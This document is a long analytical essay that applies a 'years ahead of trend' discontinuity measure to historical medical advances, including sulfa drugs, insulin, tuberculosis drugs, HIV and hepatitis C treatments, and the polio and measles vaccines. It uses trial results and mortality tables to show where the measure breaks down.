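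Weaker streptococci would have reduced deaths from both childbed fever and scarlet fever, but not from tuberculosis, which a different bacterium causes. Hurley believed that the main bacterium in childbed fever had been weakening since about 1900. Researchers have proposed the same explanation for the long decline of scarlet fever, though *Emergence of dominant toxigenic M1T1 Streptococcus pyogenes clone* calls the idea untestable. Frank Gibberd, a London obstetric surgeon, looked into this possibility in 1937 and found a hospital that used no sulfa drugs where deaths from childbed fever had also been falling, but slowly and not by much.

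Safer childbirth can't explain the fall in pneumonia deaths, and neither can weaker streptococci, because other microbes usually cause pneumonia. So someone who doubts that the drugs mattered needs several separate explanations that all took effect at about the same time. The estimate of 24 to 36 percent still isn't exact, because transfusion or better obstetric care could have caused some of that decline, particularly the part that accumulated gradually after 1937.

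### Years of progress on a flat trend

AI Impacts' formula gives enormous results when there was almost no earlier progress. British childbed fever is an extreme case. According to Loudon, the death rate stayed about the same from the mid-nineteenth century to 1934. In 1897 Charles Cullingworth, the president of the Obstetrical Society, called it a "humiliating fact" that antiseptics had not lowered the rate (*On the Undiminished Mortality from Puerperal Fever in England and Wales*).

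Suppose that the rate had been 20 per 10,000 births in 1850. It then fell by 0.5 in 84 years, and the 14.1-point drop between 1934 and 1940 was

14.1 ÷ (0.5 ÷ 84) − 6 ≈ 2,363 years ahead

| Assumed rate in 1850 | Years ahead by 1940 |
|---|---|
| 22 | 468 |
| 20 | 2,363 |
| 19.5 | No finite answer |
| 19 | −2,375 |

Nobody knows the 1850 rate precisely enough to choose between these rows. Changing it by one death in 20,000 births moves the answer from more than two thousand years to infinity, and a slightly larger change makes the answer negative.

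A flat trend is also a poor guide to what would have happened without the drugs. Penicillin was becoming available by 1944, so another effective treatment would have arrived within about a decade. Some countries had also made childbirth safer without any drug. Campop (2025), a group of historical demographers at Cambridge, notes that early and widespread training of midwives has been linked to better outcomes in Sweden, Denmark and the Netherlands, while England's Midwives Act of 1902 had no visible effect on maternal mortality. When Colebrook arrived at Queen Charlotte's in 1930, he found surprisingly low standards of antisepsis. The drugs therefore improved on the British trend partly because doctors had applied what they already knew so badly.

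The American series is less flat, but its trend still depends heavily on the starting date. Maternal mortality was 60.8 per 10,000 births in 1915, rose during the influenza pandemic of 1918, and began a steady fall only after 1929.

| Trend up to 1936 starts in | Fall per year | Years ahead in 1937 | Years ahead by 1943 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1915 | 0.19 | 40 | 163 |
| 1920 | 1.44 | 4 | 15 |
| 1921 | 0.76 | 9 | 36 |
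| 1929 | 1.81 | 3 | 11 |

The trend from 1929 is the most relevant because it shows how death rates were changing when the drugs arrived. But 1929 is also an imperfect starting point. Hoyert (2007) explains in *Maternal Mortality and Related Concepts* that the figures before 1933 cover only states that registered births, so new states joining could have moved the average.

These scores also attribute the entire fall to the drugs. If sulfa drugs cut maternal mortality by 24 to 36 percent, the 1943 rate would have been about 32 to 38 without them instead of 24.5. That gain equals four to eight years of progress at the pace since 1929, or 41 to 72 years at the pace since 1915. The trend since 1929 is more relevant, and measured against it, the drugs fall short of the ten-year threshold for a substantial discontinuity.

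Comparing the drop with ordinary fluctuations avoids dividing by a tiny number. The American rate fell by 7.9 points in 1937, while the largest fall in any of the previous fifteen years was 2.8. Something unusual clearly happened that year, even though the formula can't measure how many years of progress the drop represented. Maternal mortality had been falling by just under 3 percent a year from 1929 to 1936. It then fell by 11 percent a year until 1943, and by 14 percent a year over the next seven years, when penicillin was in use. The health reports collected in *London's Pulse* show a similar turning point. Maternal mortality in London fell very slowly until sulfa drugs arrived, and 1949 was the first year in which no woman in the county died of infection following childbirth, although fourteen died of infection after abortions.

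Pneumonia presents the opposite problem, because its trend is too noisy to measure against. American deaths from influenza and pneumonia fell from 114.9 per 100,000 in 1937 to 80.4 in 1938, about 14 years ahead of the trend since 1900. But the rate had already been as low as 95.7 in 1933, and measured from that low, the 1938 rate was almost exactly on trend.

### Who gained, and for how long

Jayachandran and colleagues found that white Americans benefited more from sulfa drugs than Black Americans did. The drugs were cheap, but patients still needed a doctor who would see them in time, and segregation kept many Black patients out of hospitals. The average national fall in deaths therefore understates what the drugs could have done if everyone had received them.

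Death rates also don't measure any benefit to children who would have survived anyway. *The Long Run Effects of Early Life Pneumonia* (2011) used census data from 1980 to 2000 to compare Americans born before and after the drugs arrived. Those born afterwards had more schooling, higher incomes and less disability, and were more likely to have jobs. People born in different years differ in many other ways, so the study also compared states. The improvements were larger in states where pneumonia had killed more people before 1937 and the drugs could therefore help more.

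A later study of the same change, *The long run economic effects of medical innovation and the role of opportunities* (2026), found that Black Americans' long-run gains were larger for those born in states with less discrimination. White Americans' gains showed no such pattern. Women of both races gained less in education and earnings than men, which the study links to the barriers that kept women out of work.

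## Drugs that made fatal diseases treatable

Sulfa drugs cured patients within days and spread within a few years, so national death rates soon reflected the improvement doctors saw. Other drugs worked or spread more slowly, and their clinical trials and national death rates can give very different impressions. Insulin kept diabetic children alive while the national death rate from diabetes went on rising. Streptomycin cut tuberculosis deaths sharply for six months, then lost most of its benefit. The main trial of three-drug treatment for HIV found a fairly small difference in deaths, but American HIV deaths fell by about two thirds in five years. Hepatitis C drugs now cure almost everyone who takes them, but American deaths from the disease have fallen by only about a third.

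### Insulin

Type 1 diabetes, which often begins in childhood, stops the body from making insulin, the hormone that lets cells take up sugar from the blood. Before insulin treatment began in 1922, half of the people who developed the disease died within two years and more than 90 percent died within five, according to Harvard Health's *People with type 1 diabetes are living longer*.

Before insulin, the leading treatment for diabetes was a near-starvation diet, which Frederick Allen promoted at the Rockefeller Hospital in New York. *Why were "starvation diets" promoted for diabetes in the pre-insulin period?* reports that six of Allen's eight patients under ten were known to be dead by February 1918, and that the other two had arrived only in the previous fourteen months.

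The best record of insulin's effect comes from Elliott Joslin's clinic in Boston. *Mortality in Type 1 Diabetes*, by Secrest, Washington and Orchard, gives the death rates below for his diabetic patients under age ten. A person-year is one patient followed for one year.

| Period | Deaths per 1,000 person-years |
|---|---|
| 1897–1914 | 824 |
| 1914–1922 | 386 |
| 1922–1926 | 61 |
| 1926–1929 | 19 |
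| 1929–1938 | 8.1 |
| 1939–1947 | 3.3 |
| 1950–1961 | 1 |

Between the midpoints of the first two periods, the death rate fell by about 6 percent a year. At that pace, the drop from 386 to 61 would have taken 30 years. It took six, so insulin put the death rate about 24 years ahead of a logarithmic trend. It was only three years ahead of a linear trend, which would have reached zero in 1929, so even a perfect cure in 1924 would have been five years early.

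The logarithmic score is more sensible, but its trend has only two points. Part of the earlier improvement may also have come from the starvation diets, which could not have kept improving survival for long. If so, insulin's true lead was larger.

Mass Moments' *August 2, 1893* reports that Joslin recorded about 200 new cases in a typical year before insulin and nearly 800 afterwards. A shift towards milder cases among his patients can't explain much of the improvement, because hardly any children with type 1 diabetes survived for long without insulin.

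Insulin looks like a failure in the national death figures. Time reported that the American death rate from diabetes was 27 per 100,000 in 1940, three times the rate forty years earlier and 68 percent higher than in 1922.

Longer survival explains part of this. Suppose 1,000 people develop diabetes each year, and all of them eventually die with the disease recorded as the cause. If they live for two years on average, there are 2,000 patients and 1,000 deaths a year. A drug then extends average survival to 20 years. Deaths drop at first but return to 1,000 a year once the number of patients has grown to 20,000, even though each patient's yearly risk of death has fallen from one in two to one in twenty. If more people are also developing the disease, the national death rate will end up higher than it was before the drug.

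Percy Stocks found in *Diabetes Mortality in 1861-1942 and Some of the Factors Affecting It* that when a death certificate in England and Wales mentioned diabetes in the 1920s, the rules officials followed attributed the death to it 91 percent of the time. For 1939, these rules assigned 7,627 deaths to diabetes, but the doctors who signed the certificates considered it the main cause in only two thirds of them. Doctors were also testing urine more often and finding milder cases, especially in older people.

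Splitting the deaths by age reveals the benefit. These are Stocks' rates for males.

| Age | Deaths per million, 1911–20 | Deaths per million, 1936–39 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under 25 | 24.9 | 12.3 | −51% |
| 25–34 | 64 | 23 | −64% |
| 45–54 | 146 | 89 | −39% |
| 65–74 | 765 | 946 | +24% |
| 75 and over | 839 | 1,589 | +89% |

The diabetes death rate among males under 55 fell by 31 percent between 1915 and 1920, before insulin. Stocks attributed this mostly to wartime rationing of sugar and other food. The rate then fell by 38 percent between 1922 and 1925, as insulin came into use. Considering only the second fall would probably give insulin too much credit for it. Stocks estimated that insulin extended patients' lives by about eight years on average.

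Many of the children insulin saved died decades later of heart and kidney disease. At Joslin's clinic between 1939 and 1959, patients diagnosed young had almost no excess deaths in their first fifteen years with diabetes, according to *The Natural History of Diabetes I Mortality*. Over the next ten years, an extra 1 to 1.5 percent of them died each year.

Access to insulin still matters more than any improvement in the drug. Gabriel Gregory and colleagues estimated in 2022 that a ten-year-old who developed type 1 diabetes could expect to live another 65 years in a high-income country and 13 in a low-income one. Thirteen years is less than a diabetic child in Boston could expect soon after insulin was introduced.

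### Tuberculosis

Tuberculosis is a bacterial infection that usually attacks the lungs. Without drugs, about 70 percent of patients with the most infectious form died within ten years. Doctors in the 1940s prescribed months of bed rest and sometimes collapsed the diseased lung so it could heal.

Streptomycin, discovered in 1943, was the first antibiotic that worked against tuberculosis. Britain could afford very little of it after the war, so the Medical Research Council ran a trial that allocated it at random among patients with severe disease in both lungs. Hospitals opened the sealed envelope containing a patient's assignment only after admitting the patient, which stopped doctors from steering healthier patients towards the drug. The James Lind Library considers the trial a landmark because its 1948 report described these precautions in detail.

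The Clinical Times reports that 4 of the 55 patients on streptomycin (7 percent) died within six months, compared with 14 of the 52 on bed rest alone (27 percent). Chance would produce a gap this large less than about one time in a hundred. The specialists who read the X-rays did not know which patients had received the drug.

Most patients who improved on streptomycin soon carried bacteria resistant to it, and many relapsed. Wallace Fox and colleagues followed the same patients for five years.

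| Time since the start of the trial | Died, streptomycin and bed rest | Died, bed rest alone |
|---|---|---|
| Six months | 7% | 27% |
| One year | 22% | 46% |
| Five years | 58% | 67% |

Streptomycin cut deaths by nearly three quarters at six months but by only about 14 percent at five years. Anyone who calculated a discontinuity from the 1948 report would have greatly overestimated the drug's effect on its own.

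Combining drugs solved the problem of resistance. Suppose a patient carries a hundred million bacteria, and one in a million resists streptomycin. The drug kills the rest, and the hundred survivors multiply. If one in a million independently resists a second drug, only one in a trillion resists both, so the patient probably carries none. A second British trial, reported in *Treatment of Pulmonary Tuberculosis with Streptomycin and Para-Amino-Salicylic Acid* (1950), tested this approach. Resistance appeared in about two thirds of the patients who took streptomycin alone and about a tenth of those who took both drugs.

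A third drug, isoniazid, arrived in 1952. In *The MRC randomized trial of streptomycin and its legacy*, John Crofton described coordinating one hospital's part of the first trial. He later treated patients in Edinburgh with all three drugs, and nearly all recovered. Treatment had become much shorter by 1975, when *Short-course chemotherapy in pulmonary tuberculosis* reported on 174 patients who took rifampicin and isoniazid for six months, with another drug for the first two. One patient failed to clear the bacteria and five relapsed within a year, a failure rate of about 3 percent. These patients had much milder disease than those of 1948, so comparing the two results doesn't accurately measure how much treatment improved.

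The American death rate from tuberculosis was already falling before any drug for it existed, so the later decline can be compared with an earlier trend. Infoplease's *Death Rates by Cause of Death, 1900-2011* gives the rate as 194.4 per 100,000 in 1900, 45.9 in 1940, 22.5 in 1950 and 6.1 in 1960. It fell by about 3.5 percent a year up to 1940, 7 percent a year in the 1940s and 12 percent a year in the 1950s. If the rate had kept falling by the same percentage each year as it did from 1900 to 1940, it would have reached its 1960 level about 36 years later than it did. At the faster pace of 1920 to 1940, it would have reached that level about 25 years later.

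A linear trend, by contrast, would have reached the 1960 rate nine years earlier. It would have hit zero in 1952 and then gone negative, so a faster decline in the earlier decades would have left a drug less room to beat the trend.

Tuberculosis deaths did not drop suddenly in any one year either. *Age-Adjusted Death Rates for Selected Causes by Race and Sex*, an official American series, shows the fastest fall of the 1940s in 1949, when the rate dropped by 13 percent. This was less than three years ahead of trend, and new rules for classifying deaths took effect that year. The 15 percent drop in 1919 was about ten years ahead of trend, although doctors had no effective drug then. The influenza pandemic of 1918 had probably killed many tuberculosis patients who would otherwise have died soon after.

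The World Health Organization's 2025 tuberculosis report estimates that the disease killed 1.23 million people in 2024, while treatment succeeded for 88 percent of patients with drug-sensitive infections. Many of the people who died were never diagnosed.

### HIV

HIV destroys the CD4 cells that coordinate the immune system. Without treatment, most people develop AIDS about ten years after infection and die of other infections or cancers within a year or two. By 1993 HIV was the most common cause of death among Americans aged 25 to 44, according to *Unintended Consequences of Life-Saving Pharmaceutical Innovations* (Beheshti, Cunningham and Eilam, 2024).

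The first HIV drug was zidovudine. In a 1987 trial led by Margaret Fischl, 19 of 137 patients on a placebo died within about six months, compared with one of 145 on zidovudine. But HIV mutates quickly, and the benefit faded as the virus became resistant, as had happened with streptomycin and tuberculosis.

From 1996, doctors treated HIV with a combination of three drugs. Two block the enzyme that copies the virus's genes into DNA, and the third, a protease inhibitor, stops new virus particles from maturing. In *A Controlled Trial of Two Nucleoside Analogues plus Indinavir*, Hammer, Squires and colleagues (1997) randomly assigned 1,156 patients with low CD4 counts to two drugs or three.

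| Result after a median of 38 weeks | Two drugs | Three drugs |
|---|---|---|
| Patients | 579 | 577 |
| New AIDS illness or death | 63 (11%) | 33 (6%) |
| Deaths | 18 (3.1%) | 8 (1.4%) |

The estimated reduction in the risk of death was 57 percent, but with so few deaths the true figure could have been anywhere from 1 to 81 percent. The two groups differed by ten deaths, compared with 18 in the much smaller zidovudine trial.

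Several features of the trial kept the difference small. Patients in the comparison group received two drugs, so the trial measured only what the third one added. An independent board stopped it early because the result was clear. More than a quarter of the two-drug group had also stopped their assigned treatment, some of them to get protease inhibitors elsewhere. Blood tests were a better guide to later results. By week 40, the average CD4 count had risen by 121 cells per cubic millimetre with three drugs and by 40 with two, and the gap was still widening. A longer trial would have found a larger difference in deaths, but continuing would have been unethical.

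National HIV deaths fell much more sharply. Beheshti and colleagues count about 42,000 in 1995 and under 14,500 in 2000. The fall was immediate because advanced AIDS, unlike early syphilis, kills quickly, so treatment prevents deaths that would have occurred within months. States that had more AIDS before 1996 used more of the new drugs and had larger falls in HIV deaths. These states' trends already differed somewhat before 1996, so the comparison doesn't perfectly isolate the drugs' effect.

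As with the recent fall in syphilis, AI Impacts' formula can't measure this success, because the earlier trend was worsening. Official statistics first counted HIV deaths separately in 1987, when there were about 13,500. Deaths then rose by about 3,560 a year until 1995, so the past rate of progress was −3,560:

(42,000 − 14,500) ÷ (−3,560) − 5 ≈ −13 years

The negative sign is one problem with the score. Another is that a less effective treatment would have scored better. If deaths had fallen only to 30,000, the score would have been about −8.

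Another option is to compare actual deaths with a forecast and report the difference as a number of deaths instead of converting it to years, though the result depends on the forecast.

| Forecast made in 1995 | Expected deaths in 2000 | Deaths below forecast |
|---|---|---|
| The rise since 1987 continues | 59,800 | 45,300 |
| Deaths stay level | 42,000 | 27,500 |
| Deaths fall by 5% a year | 32,500 | 18,000 |

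The first forecast is too pessimistic, because new infections had peaked in the mid-1980s and the yearly rise in deaths had nearly stopped by 1995. It is more reasonable to assume that, without the new drugs, yearly deaths would have stayed level or fallen slowly. Even compared with that forecast, there were roughly 18,000 to 27,500 fewer deaths in 2000 alone. The difference would be due to the new drugs and, in part, to better prevention of the infections that kill AIDS patients.

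Another measure of a breakthrough is how many years of the earlier trend it reversed. Deaths in 2000 were close to the number in 1987, so five years of treatment reversed about eight years of growth. This measure needs no forecast, but it doesn't apply to a disease that was already in decline.

Years of life gained are a better measure for comparing diseases. Rochelle Walensky and colleagues estimated in 2006 that AIDS treatment had saved at least three million years of life in the United States, and that a patient starting care in 2003 could expect to live about 13 years longer than without it. Stocks' early estimate for insulin was eight years. Both figures depend on assumptions about how long patients would have lived untreated, but neither requires an earlier trend for comparison.

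Longer, healthier lives with HIV also led to more syphilis, a harm that HIV death counts don't include. Beheshti and colleagues estimate that the new treatment led to about 53,500 additional syphilis diagnoses between 1996 and 2006.

UNAIDS, the United Nations programme on HIV, reported in 2025 that 31.6 million of the 40.8 million people living with the virus were receiving treatment. About 630,000 people died of AIDS-related illnesses in 2024. Cuts in foreign aid during 2025 put some patients' treatment at risk.

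### Hepatitis C

The hepatitis C virus spreads through blood and slowly scars the liver. Between 15 and 30 percent of people with a lasting infection develop cirrhosis, or severe scarring, within twenty years, and some of them die of liver failure or cancer. Drugs can cure hepatitis C because the virus, unlike HIV, doesn't leave copies of its genes inside human DNA, where drugs can't remove them. Doctors consider a patient cured if tests find no virus in the blood three months after treatment ends, though older trials used six months.

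The first treatment was interferon, a protein that stimulates the body's defences against viruses. Patients injected it for six months to a year and often suffered fever, exhaustion or depression. From 2011, doctors added drugs that attack the virus's enzymes, and by 2014 these worked without interferon.

The table covers genotype 1 of hepatitis C, the most common strain in the United States and a hard one to treat with interferon. John McHutchison (1998), Michael Manns (2001), Ira Jacobson (2011), Eric Lawitz (2013) and Nezam Afdhal (2014) led the trials. The year in the first row is when American regulators approved interferon for the disease, and the cure rate comes from McHutchison's trial.

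| Year | Treatment | Cured | Not cured |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1991 | Interferon for six months | 2% | 98% |
| 1998 | Interferon and ribavirin for a year | 28% | 72% |
| 2001 | Long-acting interferon and ribavirin | 42% | 58% |
| 2011 | The same with telaprevir | 75% | 25% |
| 2013 | The same with sofosbuvir instead | 89% | 11% |
| 2014 | Sofosbuvir and ledipasvir, in one daily pill | 99% | 1% |

This progress looks ordinary when measured by the cure rate. The rate rose by four percentage points a year between 1991 and 2001, so the later rise from 42 to 99 percent by 2014 was only about one year ahead of trend. Even a perfect drug would have been only slightly further ahead, because the rate cannot pass 100 percent.

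The share of patients not cured has no such ceiling on its proportional improvement. It fell by about 5 percent a year up to 2001. At that pace, the fall from 58 percent to the 1.4 percent in Afdhal's trial would have taken 71 years, and it took 13:

ln(58 ÷ 1.4) ÷ 0.0525 − 13 ≈ 58 years ahead

Recalculating the trend at each new treatment puts the advances of 2011, 2013 and 2014 about 6, 10 and 20 years ahead of it. The last two count as substantial, which suggests several jumps in quick succession rather than one sudden breakthrough.

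This metric becomes very sensitive to small changes as it approaches zero. Only 3 of the 214 patients in the 2014 group were not cured, and three more failures would have lowered the combined lead from 58 years to 45. The metric also treats a drop in failures from 2 to 1 percent the same as a drop from 80 to 40 percent, although the second drop adds forty times as many cures.

As with penicillin for syphilis, the trial figures for hepatitis C understate how much the cure rate improved among everyone who needed treatment. Many people were too ill for interferon or refused to take it, and they were not included in the trials. The new pills have few side effects and usually take eight to twelve weeks, so almost anyone can finish the course.

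The drugs reached patients slowly. A standard course of sofosbuvir cost $84,000 when the drug went on sale in the United States in 2013, and many insurers at first covered only people with advanced liver damage. Prices have since fallen sharply, but many infected people do not know they have the virus. The CDC examined laboratory records from 2013 to 2022 and found evidence that only about a third of diagnosed patients had cleared the virus. The World Health Organization estimated that about 20 percent of people with hepatitis C worldwide had received treatment by the end of 2022, and that the disease killed about 242,000 people that year.

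American death certificates listed hepatitis C in about 15,100 deaths in 2007, 19,700 in 2014 and 12,700 in 2022. Deaths were rising under the earlier trend, as they were for HIV, so the formula gives no useful score. The 35 percent fall from 2014 to 2022 is progress, but much slower than the improvement in cure rates. A cured patient with cirrhosis can still develop liver cancer, and people who inject drugs continue to catch the virus.

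Much of the delay in treating hepatitis C came from high prices and lack of diagnosis, as Egypt's experience shows. The Egyptian government negotiated low prices, tested tens of millions of people and treated more than four million. The share of Egyptians infected fell from about 10 percent to under 1 percent in little more than a decade.

### The four treatments by metric

The scores below use logarithmic trends, with linear ones in brackets. The national tuberculosis score covers all the drugs in use by 1960.

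| Treatment | Result among patients | Years ahead | National deaths | Years ahead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Insulin | Child death rate at Joslin's clinic, 386 to 61 per 1,000 person-years | 24 (3) | US rate up 68%, 1922–40 | No valid score |
| Tuberculosis drugs | Deaths at six months, 27% to 7% with streptomycin | No earlier series | US rate down 87%, 1940–60 | 36 (−9) |
| HIV combination therapy | New AIDS illness or death, 11% to 6% | No earlier series | US deaths down 65%, 1995–2000 | No valid score |
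| Hepatitis C drugs | Not cured, 58% to 1%, 2001–14 | 58 (1) | US deaths down 35%, 2014–22 | No valid score |

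## Vaccines, disease incidence and development time

Hepatitis C drugs spread slowly partly because doctors first had to find the people who were infected. Vaccines need no diagnosis, so health workers can offer one to every child in a school in one morning, and a child who can't catch the disease usually can't pass it on. Incidence, the number of new cases in a population over a period, can therefore fall faster after a vaccine than deaths usually fall after a new treatment. Reported measles in the United States fell by about 95 percent within five years of the vaccine's licence. The COVID-19 vaccines set a record for speed of development, but the margin over earlier vaccines depends heavily on which date is counted as the start.

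### The threshold for spread

A vaccine trial mainly measures direct protection of the people vaccinated. In a whole population, unvaccinated people also benefit because they meet fewer infectious people. The review *Impact of Vaccines; Health, Economic and Social Perspectives* includes both effects in a vaccine's real-life effectiveness.

Suppose that a person with measles infects 15 others when nobody is immune, a typical estimate. If a share p of the population is immune, that person infects 15 × (1 − p) others. Each round of infection is smaller than the last once this number drops below one, which requires

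p > 1 − 1/15 ≈ 93 percent

Small changes near the threshold have large effects. When 90 percent of people are immune, each case leads to 1.5 more, and one case grows to about 58 new cases in the tenth round of spread. When 95 percent are immune, each case leads to 0.75 more and the outbreak dies out. Polio spreads less easily, so its threshold is nearer 80 to 86 percent.

The formula assumes that people mix evenly, but unvaccinated families often live near each other or share a school, so a disease can spread locally even when the national vaccination rate is above the threshold.

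### The 1954 polio trial

Most people who catch poliovirus never notice, but it paralyses a few. Jonas Salk's vaccine used virus killed with formaldehyde. Meier explains in *The Biggest Public Health Experiment Ever* that distributing the vaccine and seeing whether cases fell would not have shown whether it worked, because cases had dropped by more than two thirds between 1931 and 1932 without any vaccine.

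Polio was also so rare that testing a vaccine required a very large trial. At 50 cases per 100,000 children, a vaccine that worked half the time would result in about 10 cases among 40,000 vaccinated children, compared with 20 among 40,000 unvaccinated children, and that difference could easily be due to chance.

The original plan for the 1954 polio vaccine trial was to vaccinate second-graders whose parents agreed and compare them with all first- and third-graders. Some health departments objected that doctors would know which children had received the vaccine, and that families who volunteered might differ from those who refused. About half the areas therefore gave volunteers either vaccine or salt water at random, and neither families nor doctors knew which. *Evaluation of the 1954 Poliomyelitis Vaccine Field Trial* (Francis, 1955) reported the results.

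| Group | Children | Paralytic cases | Cases per 100,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random areas, vaccine | 200,745 | 33 | 16 |
| Random areas, salt water | 201,229 | 115 | 57 |
| Random areas, no full course of either | 338,778 | 121 | 36 |
| Other areas, vaccinated second-graders | 221,998 | 38 | 17 |
| Other areas, first- and third-graders | 725,173 | 330 | 46 |

The vaccine reduced paralytic polio by 72 percent in the random areas and by 62 percent in the other areas. Counting only laboratory-confirmed paralytic cases in the random areas raises the estimate to 80 to 90 percent, because some of the patients without laboratory confirmation probably had a different disease.

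A group of children, most of whose families had declined to take part, had less polio than the volunteers who received salt water. Meier notes that the volunteers tended to be better off, and that polio affected such families most. In poorer homes, babies tended to be exposed to the virus while their mothers' antibodies still protected them, and became immune. The first- and third-graders included children from families that would have volunteered and families that would have declined, so using them as the comparison group made the vaccine look less effective than it was.

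### Polio cases after 1955

American doctors began using the vaccine widely in 1955. The case counts come from CDC's *Poliomyelitis Surveillance Summary 1974-1976* (1977).

| Year | All reported cases | Paralytic cases |
|---|---|---|
| 1952 | 57,879 | 21,269 |
| 1953 | 35,592 | 15,648 |
| 1954 | 38,475 | 18,308 |
| 1955 | 28,985 | 13,850 |
| 1956 | 15,140 | 7,911 |
| 1957 | 5,484 | 2,499 |
| 1958 | 5,787 | 3,697 |
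| 1959 | 8,425 | 6,289 |
| 1960 | 3,190 | 2,525 |
| 1961 | 1,312 | 988 |
| 1962 | 910 | 762 |

Between 1954 and 1957, the rate fell by 87 percent, from 23.9 to 3.2 cases per 100,000 people. This drop alone is not decisive. The Census Bureau's table *Specified Reportable Diseases* shows an 88 percent fall in a single year, from 1916 to 1917, because an epidemic ended. Such swings also make AI Impacts' formula almost useless here.

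| Trend up to 1954 starts in | Rate that year | Years ahead by 1957 |
|---|---|---|
| 1912 | 5.5 | No valid score |
| 1916 | 41.1 | 43 |
| 1949 | 28.3 | 21 |
| 1952 | 37.2 | 0 |

Polio was more common in 1954 than in 1912, so the first trend was upward. In the last trend, the end of the 1952 epidemic counts as ordinary progress, so none of the decline in polio is credited to the vaccine.

Comparing the rate with earlier averages works better, particularly when a few more years are included. By 1957 the rate was 91 percent below the 1952 peak and 85 percent below the average for 1945–54, but only 52 percent below the average for 1935–44. By 1961 these reductions were 98, 97 and 90 percent. The 1961 rate of 0.7 was also lower than the rate in any year from 1912 to 1954.

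In *Surveillance of Poliomyelitis in the United States in 1956*, Nathanson, Hall and colleagues (1957) declined to credit the vaccine with that year's low total and looked for evidence that did not depend on earlier years. They estimated that at least half of Americans under 20 had received some vaccine by midsummer, but only 21 percent of paralytic cases in that age group were in vaccinated people. If the vaccinated and unvaccinated groups were equal in size, the vaccine prevented (79 − 21) ÷ 79, or about 73 percent, of paralytic cases among the vaccinated. Paralysis was also unusually rare at ages eight and nine, the ages of most children vaccinated in the school clinics of 1955, and a natural decline in the epidemic would be unlikely to spare those two ages in particular.

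Changes in diagnosis explain some of the fall in total cases. Morris, Witte and colleagues note in *Surveillance of Poliomyelitis in the United States, 1962-65* that laboratories had become better at recognizing other viruses that cause illness resembling mild polio. Paralytic polio is harder to confuse with other illnesses, and paralytic cases fell by 95 percent between 1954 and 1961. The definition of paralytic polio also tightened, but that can't plausibly account for most of the drop.

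The decline was uneven. Officials suspended distribution in 1955 after some early lots of vaccine containing live virus caused paralysis. Meier thinks this slowed the vaccination campaign. There were two and a half times as many paralytic cases in 1959 as in 1957, and cases in these years were concentrated among unvaccinated preschool children.

A live oral vaccine soon replaced Salk's killed vaccine, so Meier doubts that anyone can know whether Salk's would have eliminated polio alone. Salk's vaccine had already produced most of the decline, though, before large campaigns with the oral vaccine began in 1962. The oral vaccine could also cause paralysis. Of the 132 paralytic cases in the United States from 1969 to 1976, 44 were in people who had recently taken it or been in contact with someone who had. The country returned to using only killed vaccine in 2000.

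### Measles cases and measles deaths

Measles also came in epidemics, but its long-run level barely changed. *The Importance of Measles as a Health Problem*, by Langmuir, Henderson and colleagues, plotted American figures from 1912 to 1959, which showed a stable case rate and a steadily falling death rate. Surveys cited in *Impact of measles in the United States* (1983) indicated that 95 percent of people had caught measles by age 15. When nearly every child catches a disease once, the number of infections each year roughly follows the number of births. Better food and nursing might help a child survive measles but could not prevent infection.

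| Period | Reported measles cases per 100,000 people |
|---|---|
| 1912–21, yearly average | 389 |
| 1933–42, yearly average | 426 |
| 1953–62, yearly average | 310 |
| 1965 | 135 |
| 1966 | 104 |
| 1967 | 32 |
| 1968 | 11 |

The first measles vaccine received its American licence in March 1963. Ten-year averages smooth out the epidemics, so they give a more stable trend than single years do. Between the first and third periods in the table, the average fell by 1.93 a year. Measured from the middle of the third period, the 1968 rate was

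(310.4 − 11.1) ÷ 1.93 − 10.5 ≈ 145 years ahead

Starting the trend with 1933–42 instead gives 41 years, and logarithmic trends give between about 200 and 590 years. Doctors reported roughly half a million cases a year when three to four million people were infected, but underreporting could explain the pattern only if reporting had collapsed within four years. This is one of the strongest results in medicine on this kind of measure, although the fall took several years and is better described as a very fast change in rate than as a single jump.

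The same vaccine barely stands out against the earlier trend in deaths. CDC's *History of Measles* gives an average of 6,000 measles-related deaths a year in the first decade of national reporting, which began in 1912. By 1953–62 the average had fallen to 440. At that pace, preventing every remaining death equalled only about three years of progress. The reasons for the earlier decline are part of the wider debate about mortality before modern medicine.

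Shortly before the measles vaccine arrived, Langmuir and colleagues acknowledged that the number of deaths did not make the disease important. They wanted to prevent it because children suffered high fever and delirium, and because prevention was becoming possible.

### Other diseases, and objections to before-and-after comparisons

*Historical Comparisons of Morbidity and Mortality for Vaccine-Preventable Diseases in the United States* (Roush and Murphy, 2007) compares average yearly cases before vaccination with cases in 2006. The 2025 figures come from CDC's *Comparison of 20th Century Annual Morbidity and Current Morbidity*. The last column is from van Panhuis, Grefenstette and colleagues (2013), in *Contagious Diseases in the United States from 1888 to the Present*, who digitized more than a century of weekly disease reports.

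| Disease | Yearly cases before | 2006 | 2025 | Years from licence until vaccination prevented 95% of cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Measles | 530,217 | 55 | 1,975 | 5 |
| Polio (paralytic) | 16,316 | 0 | 0 | 8 |
| Whooping cough | 200,752 | 15,632 | 28,132 | 17 |
| Diphtheria | 21,053 | 0 | 0 | 19 |
| Mumps | 162,344 | 6,584 | 336 | – |

How quickly a disease declined depended on the vaccination programme as well as the vaccine. Van Panhuis and colleagues attribute the slow declines in diphtheria and whooping cough to slower rollouts in an earlier era. Mumps persisted until the late 1970s although its vaccine had been available since 1967.

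Vaccines prevented an estimated 103 million cases of seven diseases between 1924 and 2011. The estimate assumes that each disease would have continued at its median weekly rate from before the vaccine, and subtracts the cases that doctors actually reported. Using unusually low weeks as the baseline gives 72 million, and using unusually high weeks gives 148 million.

This method credits vaccines with the effects of every other improvement since their introduction. Hepatitis A was already declining in much of the country in the late 1970s, probably because of cleaner water, well before its vaccine arrived in 1995. Roush and Murphy, who also did not adjust for other causes, note that tetanus was falling before its vaccine too. But doctors probably left a larger share of cases unreported before vaccination, so the true number prevented could be higher.

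The choice of baseline can matter even more. Roush and Murphy's figure for diphtheria covers 1936–45, when vaccination had already greatly reduced the disease. *Health and Economic Benefits of Routine Childhood Immunizations*, a CDC modeling study, estimates that vaccines will prevent 7.5 million diphtheria cases among Americans born from 1994 to 2023, or about 250,000 per birth year. This is twelve times the annual average for 1936–45. Diphtheria accounts for two thirds of the 1.13 million deaths the study estimates vaccines will prevent.

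Its measles estimate also seems high. It implies that vaccination prevented about 2,800 deaths among the children born in each year, but measles killed only 440 Americans a year just before the vaccine, when about as many children were born. Counts of prevented deaths are therefore less reliable than the fall in cases.

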